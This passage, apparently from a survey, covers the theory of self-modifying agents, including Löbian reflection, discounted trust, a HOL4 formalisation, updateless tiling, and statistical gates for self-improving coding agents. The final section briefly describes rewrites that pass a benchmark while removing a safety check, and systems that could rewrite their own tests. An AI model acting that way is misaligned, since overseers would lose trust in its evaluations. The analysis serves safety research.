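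γ₀u₀ + … + γ_M u_M + (γ_{M+1} + γ_{M+2} + …) ≥ γ₀d₀ + … + γ_N d_N.

The left side counts the action's utility up to step M and assumes the best possible utility, 1, at every later step. The right side counts the default's utility up to step N and assumes 0 afterwards. Both assumptions favor the action as much as possible, so the finite version can fail only if the action is really worse than the default.

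Suppose first that the discounted theorem is true. No utility exceeds 1, so the left side of the finite version is at least Σ γₜuₜ. No utility is negative, so the right side is at most Σ γₜdₜ. The finite version therefore holds for every M and N.

Now suppose that the finite version holds for every M and N. For fixed N, as M grows, the bracket shrinks towards 0 because the weights have a finite sum, and the left side approaches Σ γₜuₜ. This sum is therefore at least γ₀d₀ + … + γ_N d_N for every N. As N grows, the right side approaches Σ γₜdₜ, so Σ γₜuₜ ≥ Σ γₜdₜ, and the two statements are equivalent.

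The finite version is a Π₁ sentence if a program can compute the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights as exact fractions. The bracket then equals that sum minus the weights up to M, so a finite calculation can settle the claim for each pair M and N. An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore infer that any comparison its successor proves in Tₙ₊₁ is true. Fallenstein and Soares state that this leads to a result like their earlier one about successors, but omit the details.

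The condition about computing utilities is somewhat restrictive. The utility at step 50 depends on what every successor does up to that step, so all the successors' suggesters have to finish their searches.

### A button that loses half its value

Suppose pressing the button now is worth 1, pressing it at the next step is worth ½, at the step after that ¼, and so on. Never pressing it is worth 0. The default is to press at once. In the notation above, γₜ = 1/2ᵗ, and the utility is 1 at the step when someone first presses the button and 0 at all others.

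The right side of the finite comparison is 1 for every N. The left side for three ways of waiting is:

| What happens after waiting | M = 0 | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone presses at step 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + ¼ = ¾ |
| Someone presses at step 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + ½ = ½ | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |
| Nobody ever presses | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + ½ = ½ | 0 + ¼ = ¼ |

By M = 2, every row has fallen below 1, so waiting is worse than the default whatever the successors do. A sound theory cannot prove that waiting is at least as good as the default. The agent presses the button because a successor's press is now worse than its own.

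Because of discounting, PA can prove that waiting is worth at most ½, so even an agent that used the unsound sequence would have to press. The sound sequence matters when it is worth waiting for a while. Suppose pressing is worth 0.5 now, 0.75 at step 1, 0.375 at step 2, and half the previous value at each later step. The agent can wait once, because it can trust a successor whose default, pressing at step 1, is worth 0.75. The successor cannot find a proof that waiting longer would be worth at least as much as its default, so it presses.

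A drawback of this solution is that it excludes the goal that caused the problem. If two plans are identical for the first thousand steps, their discounted values can differ by no more than the combined weight of all later steps, so a press at step 1000 can't be worth much more than no press. A designer who doesn't care when the button is pressed therefore cannot write that goal as a discounted sum. This matters little for many real tasks, such as repairing a dam, where finishing in a million years is about as useful as never finishing.

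The agent still needs an upper bound on the value of its default. If the default is to keep checking proofs, as in a Gödel machine, discounting helps only when it is steep. Suppose the weights sum to 1 and the machine gets no reward in the first step unless it accepts a rewrite now. If the weights halve at each step, the first step carries half the total, so continuing to check proofs is worth at most 0.5 and the machine can accept a rewrite worth 0.9. If the weights fall by only 1% a step, continuing could be worth up to 0.99, so the machine has to reject the same rewrite.

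| Construction | Number of successors | Are the theories sound? | Comparison with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing theories | Limited | Yes, given a large cardinal | Any, until the levels run out |
| Infinite sequence of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | Unlimited | No | Any, but it may be false |
| Parametric polymorphism | Unlimited | Yes, for every value of κ | None in the original rule |
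| Infinite sequence of Christiano and Fallenstein | Unlimited | Yes | Discounted only |

### A version in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, implemented model polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay.

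The work involves two copies of the logic. The software runs outer HOL, and inner HOL is a description of HOL written within outer HOL. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. To show that whatever inner HOL proves is true, Fallenstein and Kumar had to build a model in which each inner sentence means the same as its outer counterpart. Their software, about 1,800 lines of code supported by 1,000 lines of proof scripts, constructs such a model for a given sentence and proves that the two meanings match.

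Much of the unexpected difficulty came from another kind of polymorphism, which is built into HOL. A single definition, such as that of a list, applies to infinitely many types of object. The software therefore fixes a definition's meaning only for the finitely many types that a given sentence uses.

By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an assumption that inner HOL lacks. Here, the assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. The inner proof can't use this assumption, so the principle works only once. If outer HOL assumes n + 1 such cardinals, it can trust inner proofs that assume n of them. This is the same countdown as with decreasing theories, and model polymorphism removes it by leaving the number of cardinals unspecified.

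Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that controls replacements. Let Safe(v, t) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. Let Large(t) be the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The first version, v₀, installs a new version v only with a proof in inner HOL that

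for every t, Large(t) → Safe(v, t).

The designers verify v₀ as follows:

1. Apart from its replacement mechanism, v₀ is safe. They check this directly, which gives Safe(v₀, 0).
2. Suppose v₀ installs v. Then inner HOL has proved the sentence above.
3. By the reflection principle, for every t, Large(t + 1) → Safe(v, t).
4. Assume Large(t + 1). Every version that v₀ could install is then safe through t updates. Installing it is one more update, so Safe(v₀, t + 1).
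5. With line 1, this gives: for every t, Large(t) → Safe(v₀, t).

Line 5 has the same form as the proof that v₀ requires of its replacements, so v₀ meets its own standard, and a later version with the same mechanism can too. Line 3 requires one more cardinal but covers one fewer update, and the extra update at line 4 makes up the difference. To conclude that v₀ is safe through any number of updates, the designers must assume Large(t) for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption but one that set theorists use.

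If the operating system receives no acceptable proof, it defaults to keeping its current version. As under the "∅ or G" rule, it never compares an update with that default. It would accept an update that never wrote any files, because such a system would never overwrite the protected one.

### What the reviewers thought

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked one outside expert and two of its own advisers to review the paper. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that they disagreed more about the work's usefulness than about its quality.

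The outside expert who reviewed the work knew of no earlier system, in a general-purpose logic with computer-checked proofs, that could reason to any chosen depth about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs. The reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. But the paper did not apply its principle to an actual self-updating program, and it lacked a working proof checker inside HOL, which the operating system would need to examine its updates. The reviewer thought the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict.

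Both advisers doubted that future AI systems would face the problem. The first expected researchers to train systems to reason well and judge their reliability by experience, without understanding their reasoning well enough to prove much about it. This adviser still considered the paper a real step forward and rated it about as promising as other safety research. The second rated it below average and saw easier ways to avoid the obstacle. One was to add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of successors. Another was to divide the agent into modules and let it improve some of them as long as they kept certain weak properties.

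Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help. He agreed that a large finite supply of trust would help in a sense. Designers who only wanted to run a proof-based agent could pick a large number of levels, but MIRI was studying the obstacle because it revealed a gap in the theory of how a reasoner can think about itself. This is a fair defense of the research, but Soares concedes the adviser's practical point, since an agent with a million levels of trust is unlikely to need more.

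Soares accepted the outside expert's criticisms. Kumar was leading a follow-up project to build agents that used the method, and it was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development. Soares hoped to encourage people who write verification tools to make them suitable for self-modifying systems, though he did not expect advanced AI to consist of theorem provers.

Soares answered the objection that real agents will rely on rules of thumb by arguing that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. He and the first adviser did agree that a sound way to reason with probabilities would probably avoid the problem, since people more or less trust their own judgment without having proved it reliable.

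## Replacing proofs with beliefs and tests (2016 to 2026)

The Gödel machine had to reject a timetable worth 0.9 because it could not prove that carrying on was worth less. An agent that estimated the value of carrying on at 0.2 would have accepted the timetable. Since 2016, several researchers have replaced proofs with estimates, taken either from the agent's own beliefs or from tests of the modified agent.

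*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) belongs to the first group. The default is to keep the current policy, and the agent's beliefs about the world determine its value. The paper assumes "modification independence", meaning that the agent's utility and expected observations depend on its outward actions but not on changes to its own code. The assumption fails if, for example, the reservoir's operators respond to any rewrite by switching the controller off. The paper shows that when the assumption holds, designers do not need to penalize self-modification in the utility function to prevent dangerous rewrites.

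### Prices for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent has to calculate them, and it may need to act before it has finished. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI addressed this in 2016 with logical induction. A logical inductor assigns each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. It sets these prices so that no efficient program trading at them can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The prices may start almost arbitrary, but they improve with time.

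An agent can use such prices to value "whatever I will choose later" without knowing what it will choose. A tiling result exists for an agent of this kind that picks action 0 or 1 at every turn, forever. Its utility function assigns a number from 0 to 1 to the whole infinite sequence of actions, and must be computable and continuous. Continuous here means that the first t actions determine the utility to within a margin that shrinks to zero as t grows. Like discounting, continuity excludes the goal of getting a button pressed at some point, no matter when.

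At each turn the agent compares an estimate for taking 0 with one for taking 1, each assuming that it continues to choose for itself afterwards, and takes the action with the higher estimate. All such differences become tiny late in the sequence, so the result uses the differences divided by the shrinking margin. Otherwise any two plans would eventually count as equal.

The default is for the agent to go on choosing for itself. The alternative is to let an efficient program B make the next few choices. The result also assumes that the agent's estimate for "I take whichever action I choose" approaches its estimate for the specific action it does choose, even if its last few actions had been different. The argument then runs as follows:

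1. By this assumption, choosing for itself looks about as good to the agent as the specific action it will choose.
2. By the agent's rule, that action looks at least as good as B's. The agent therefore expects no gain from letting B choose once.
3. Suppose B makes the next k choices. The agent's present estimate is close to what it expects its own estimate to be after those choices.
4. At that point steps 1 and 2 apply again, so letting B make one more choice looks no better than taking back control.
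5. Repeating this covers any fixed number of steps.

The expected gain from handing over to B therefore falls to zero or below. Step 3 replaces the reflection schema. The agent assumes only that its later estimates are not wrong in a direction it can already predict, not that they are true, and this assumption needs to hold only approximately.

The result is narrow, and the places where its proof fails show what a stronger result would have to overcome. The most serious limitation is that the agent must be able to work out B's actions in advance, so B cannot respond to the environment or consult the inductor's future prices. This rules out a successor as clever as the agent, which is the case the Vingean principle is meant to cover.

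The number of steps must also stay fixed. Ten binary choices have 1,024 possible histories, and the agent's estimates must become accurate for all of them. If the number of steps grew with time, new histories might appear faster than the agent could learn to judge them. Such an agent can be sure that a plan would succeed if followed to the end, yet not start it because it doubts that it will keep going. The button agent had the opposite fault of trusting its later selves too much.

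Other obstacles come from the environment and from the agent's evidence:

- A hostile environment can predict the agent's choice and punish whichever action it takes. "Whatever I choose" is then worth 0, while each specific action looks worth ½, so the main assumption fails.
- An agent learns little about actions it never takes, and a rewrite of its own code is usually one of them.
- An agent that forgets its past actions will later judge its situation with less information than it has now, so its future opinion is a worse guide.
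- The traders need a record of the agent's past actions. Without one, they may never find the statements that describe the agent's actual situation among all the others.

Treating utility as a function of actions avoids the false comparisons of the 5-and-10 problem, as it did for the 2014 agent. But such a function cannot describe a world that responds to predictions about the agent. The usual alternative, conditional probability, works badly for long sequences of actions, because any particular sequence is so improbable that small errors in its probability cause large errors in its estimated value.

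### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues chose updateless agents for their tiling theorems because such agents have less reason to bind their future selves. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that updates its beliefs after seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent takes the action that looks best from its prior, the beliefs it held before any observation, so it pays without needing the rewrite.

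Their main theorem concerns UDT 1.0, a version that chooses separately for each observation. Let m be an action that modifies the agent. The theorem states that

E[u | the agent takes m] ≤ max E[u | the agent takes a],

where u is utility, E is the expected value under the prior, and the maximum covers every available action a that leaves the agent unmodified. It makes five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: m changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and does not force further modifications.
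- Fine-grained fairness: m is worth the same as an action that looks identical from outside, such as pretending to use a soldering iron, provided the agent would later respond as the modification requires anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: consider the best pair of actions for the two observations. The agent's estimate for "I will later take my part of the best pair" must be at least the value of that pair.
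- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0.

Suppose the sluice-gate controller could rewire itself now so that it will open the gate halfway if the water reaches four meters. It could also pretend to rewire itself, or inspect the pumps. The outcomes are worth:

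| Action now | If it later opens the gate halfway | If it later leaves the gate shut |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend to rewire | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Inspect the pumps | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The proof goes through these steps:

1. By fairness, rewiring is worth 0.6, the same as pretending and then opening the gate halfway.
2. This is no more than the value of the best pair, which is 0.8 for inspecting the pumps and then opening the gate.
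3. By faith in joint argmax, inspecting the pumps and later taking "my part of the best pair" is worth at least 0.8.
4. By action coordination, that later action is also the one that will look best on its own.
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, the agent will take it. So inspecting the pumps is worth at least 0.8, and rewiring is no better.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. If the agent thought there was only a 40% chance that its later calculation would favor opening the gate, inspecting the pumps would be worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56, and it would prefer to rewire. Demski and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* makes the same criticism, and correctly adds that if the estimate falls short by some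 amount, rewiring can look better by at most that amount. In this example, the estimate falls short by 0.24 and rewiring looks better by 0.04.

Action coordination rules out another kind of failure. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above two-thirds, red has the higher expected payoff, so the agent can end up with $5 instead of $10. It would then choose to rewrite itself to press green.

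The inequality in "no strict preference" runs in the opposite direction from the one in "provably no worse than the default." A meliorizing rule permits a rewrite that is at least as good as the default, whereas under the theorem a rewrite is never better than the best alternative. If that alternative were the default, a meliorizing agent could accept only rewrites that tied with it. The theorem also concerns only what the agent believes, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs may see no reason to correct itself. An indifferent agent may still modify itself, so barnacles remain possible.

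The prior is also a problem for an agent that learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues want to combine UDT with logical induction, but a logical inductor's early prices, which represent its beliefs, can be almost anything. A UDT agent does what it would have committed to at the start, which is unattractive if its beliefs at the start were nearly arbitrary.

### Keeping the parent as well as the child

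The *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proof with a score on coding tasks. Jenny Zhang and colleagues began with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to read, write and run code. At each iteration the system picks an existing agent, which studies the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, creating a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, attempt 200 tasks in all.

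A new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, even if it performs worse than its parent. The parent stays in the archive, so a bad modification doesn't replace anything. When the system picks the next parent, it favors agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

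Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule that accepted only agents scoring at least as well as their parents would have ended that line. A version of the system that kept no archive and always modified its latest working agent did worse, because one poor change made later improvements harder. Another version, in which the original agent made all the modifications, improved at first and then slowed.

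This is a reasonable way to search, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent's true success rate is as high. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20% and attempted 60 tasks, the best would probably score above 30% by luck. A rise from 20% to 50% is far too large to be luck, but many of the smaller steps along the way could be.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade (the agent and its descendants). This restores part of Schmidhuber's comparison, which also counted later rewrites. But the system estimates the value of later rewrites from the descendants observed so far, so it needs no upper bound on what later searches might find.

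### A test against the current version

The top-ranked agent in the archive is only the best found so far, and a system needs better evidence than that to replace its current version. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires each candidate to beat the current version, which is the default, in a statistical test on fresh data. The system measures both on the same tasks and keeps the current version unless the candidate passes.

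One of their tests works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and bets 20% of it on the candidate at each task. The stake is multiplied by 1.2 if only the candidate succeeds, multiplied by 0.8 if only the current version succeeds, and otherwise unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the stake at any time and accept the candidate once the stake reaches 1/α. For α = 0.025 the target is 40, which takes 21 wins if there are no losses.

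Repeated testing creates another problem. If each test had an independent 5% chance of passing a useless candidate, 100 useless candidates would produce at least one false acceptance with a probability above 99%. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget δ and give test number k the share

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K shares add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which stays below δ however many tests there are. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083, and the tenth about 0.00045. The probability that every accepted version is strictly better than the one before is then at least 95%. This guarantee assumes valid tests and a fixed measure of performance, and the system may still find no improvements.

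Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that calculates integrals, where they knew the true effect of every change. In 2,000 simulated runs, a quick screening test let through at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs, while their method let through none. The final success rate rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and their method needed about nine times as many evaluations. A plain test at the 5% level, with no shared budget, did just as well. In a second set of simulations, their method made fewer errors than the plain test but ended with lower performance, because it also rejected more real improvements. Nearly all the errors it avoided involved accepting changes that had no effect.

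They also ran it on an image classifier. The first candidate beat the current version by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 test draws, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but was 0.016 points worse in the test, so the system rejected it.

The shrinking budget again leads to permanent inaction. At the tenth test the stake has to reach 2,200, the equivalent of 43 wins in a row. In the simulations, one small but real improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level and a 4.6% chance at the tenth test's level. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence in each test can favor a candidate, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the system will stop accepting them.

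Looser standards can let small losses accumulate. Earlier research on medical software, which Wu and colleagues cite, calls this "bio-creep". Each update passes a test of being not much worse than the last, but if each may lose one percentage point, twenty updates can lose twenty. Requiring a proof that each update is at least as good as the last prevents this drift. A finite test cannot show exact equality, so designers who rely on tests have to require a gain or tolerate a possible loss.

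### Failed tasks and tasks that used to work

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their harness, which is the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Such an agent usually works on tasks it has failed, and a change that fixes those may damage others. Let Z be the current agent's failure rate, L the contribution of the failed tasks to the change in average reward, and D the average size of the change on tasks that used to work. The total gain is then at least

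L − (1 − Z) × D.

If the agent fails 30% of its tasks and rewards on the others change by 0.05 on average, the possible loss is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so L must exceed 0.035. The "Two-Gate" rule sets a minimum for the estimated L and a maximum for the estimated D, then subtracts allowances for measurement error. It accepts a change only if the remainder, Δ, is positive. If the designers set the error level for the whole run at 5%, then with at least 95% probability the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of the Δs of all accepted changes.

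The rule cannot accept further changes once the current agent's average reward is high enough. Suppose the failure rate is 10%, the permitted change on working tasks is 0.05, and the combined measurement errors come to 0.04. Once the average reward reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.915, no possible gain is large enough to cover the possible loss. The Gödel machine faced a similar difficulty because it had to allow for the best its default might achieve, whereas this rule has to allow for the most that a candidate might have broken. Cai and colleagues can raise the limit by measuring each candidate's actual losses, but verifying smaller gains can require more tests.

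*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' test with a system that has a fixed error budget and makes no change when it returns "no solution found". Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent influences the tasks and the evaluator used to judge it. In single runs on 52 SWE-bench tasks, his full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. The live runs left out the component that tests changes to the harness because it took too long, so these gains are not evidence for the test itself.

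### Old difficulties in new forms

| Approach | What replaces the proof | Default | How the agent or system values the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification-independent beliefs | Expected utility | Keep the current policy | From its beliefs |
| Logical inductor | Market prices | Go on choosing for itself | From prices that improve with time |
| Updateless agent | Expected utility under a prior | None fixed; the theorem uses the best action without a rewrite | From the prior, with strong assumptions |
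| Archive of coding agents | Benchmark scores | None; the parent stays in the archive | From its own score |
| Statistical gates | Tests with a limited error rate | Keep the current version | From tests on sampled tasks |

Testing removes the need for an upper bound on everything the default might lead to, because the system runs the current version and measures it. It also removes the false comparisons of the 5-and-10 problem, because the system actually runs both versions. This works for software tasks, which a system can repeat, but the operators of a reservoir cannot run the same flood twice. They would have to rely on a simulation, and the reliability of the result would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

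Wu and colleagues avoid the Löbian obstacle in a less satisfying way, by putting the tests, data and error budget in a protected layer that candidates cannot change. No version therefore has to trust a new verifier. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise cannot change how it keeps its archive or picks parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can edit their own self-modification procedure. If such a system could also rewrite its tests, a good score under the old tests would be weak evidence about which changes the new ones would accept.

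Endless postponement is less of a threat when a test has a deadline, because an agent that leaves the task to a successor scores nothing. But an agent can still be shortsighted. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an improvement leaves the agent unable to produce any further acceptable change. A test of present performance cannot detect this problem, which Schmidhuber's comparison was meant to catch.

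Testing also lets barnacles back in, because tests miss changes they do not measure. A rewrite that fixes ten bugs and removes a safety check will pass if the benchmark counts only bugs. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify such faults over generations, though they found no harmful behavior in their own agents. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change, precautions that limit the damage a bad version can do in a way that the score alone would not.
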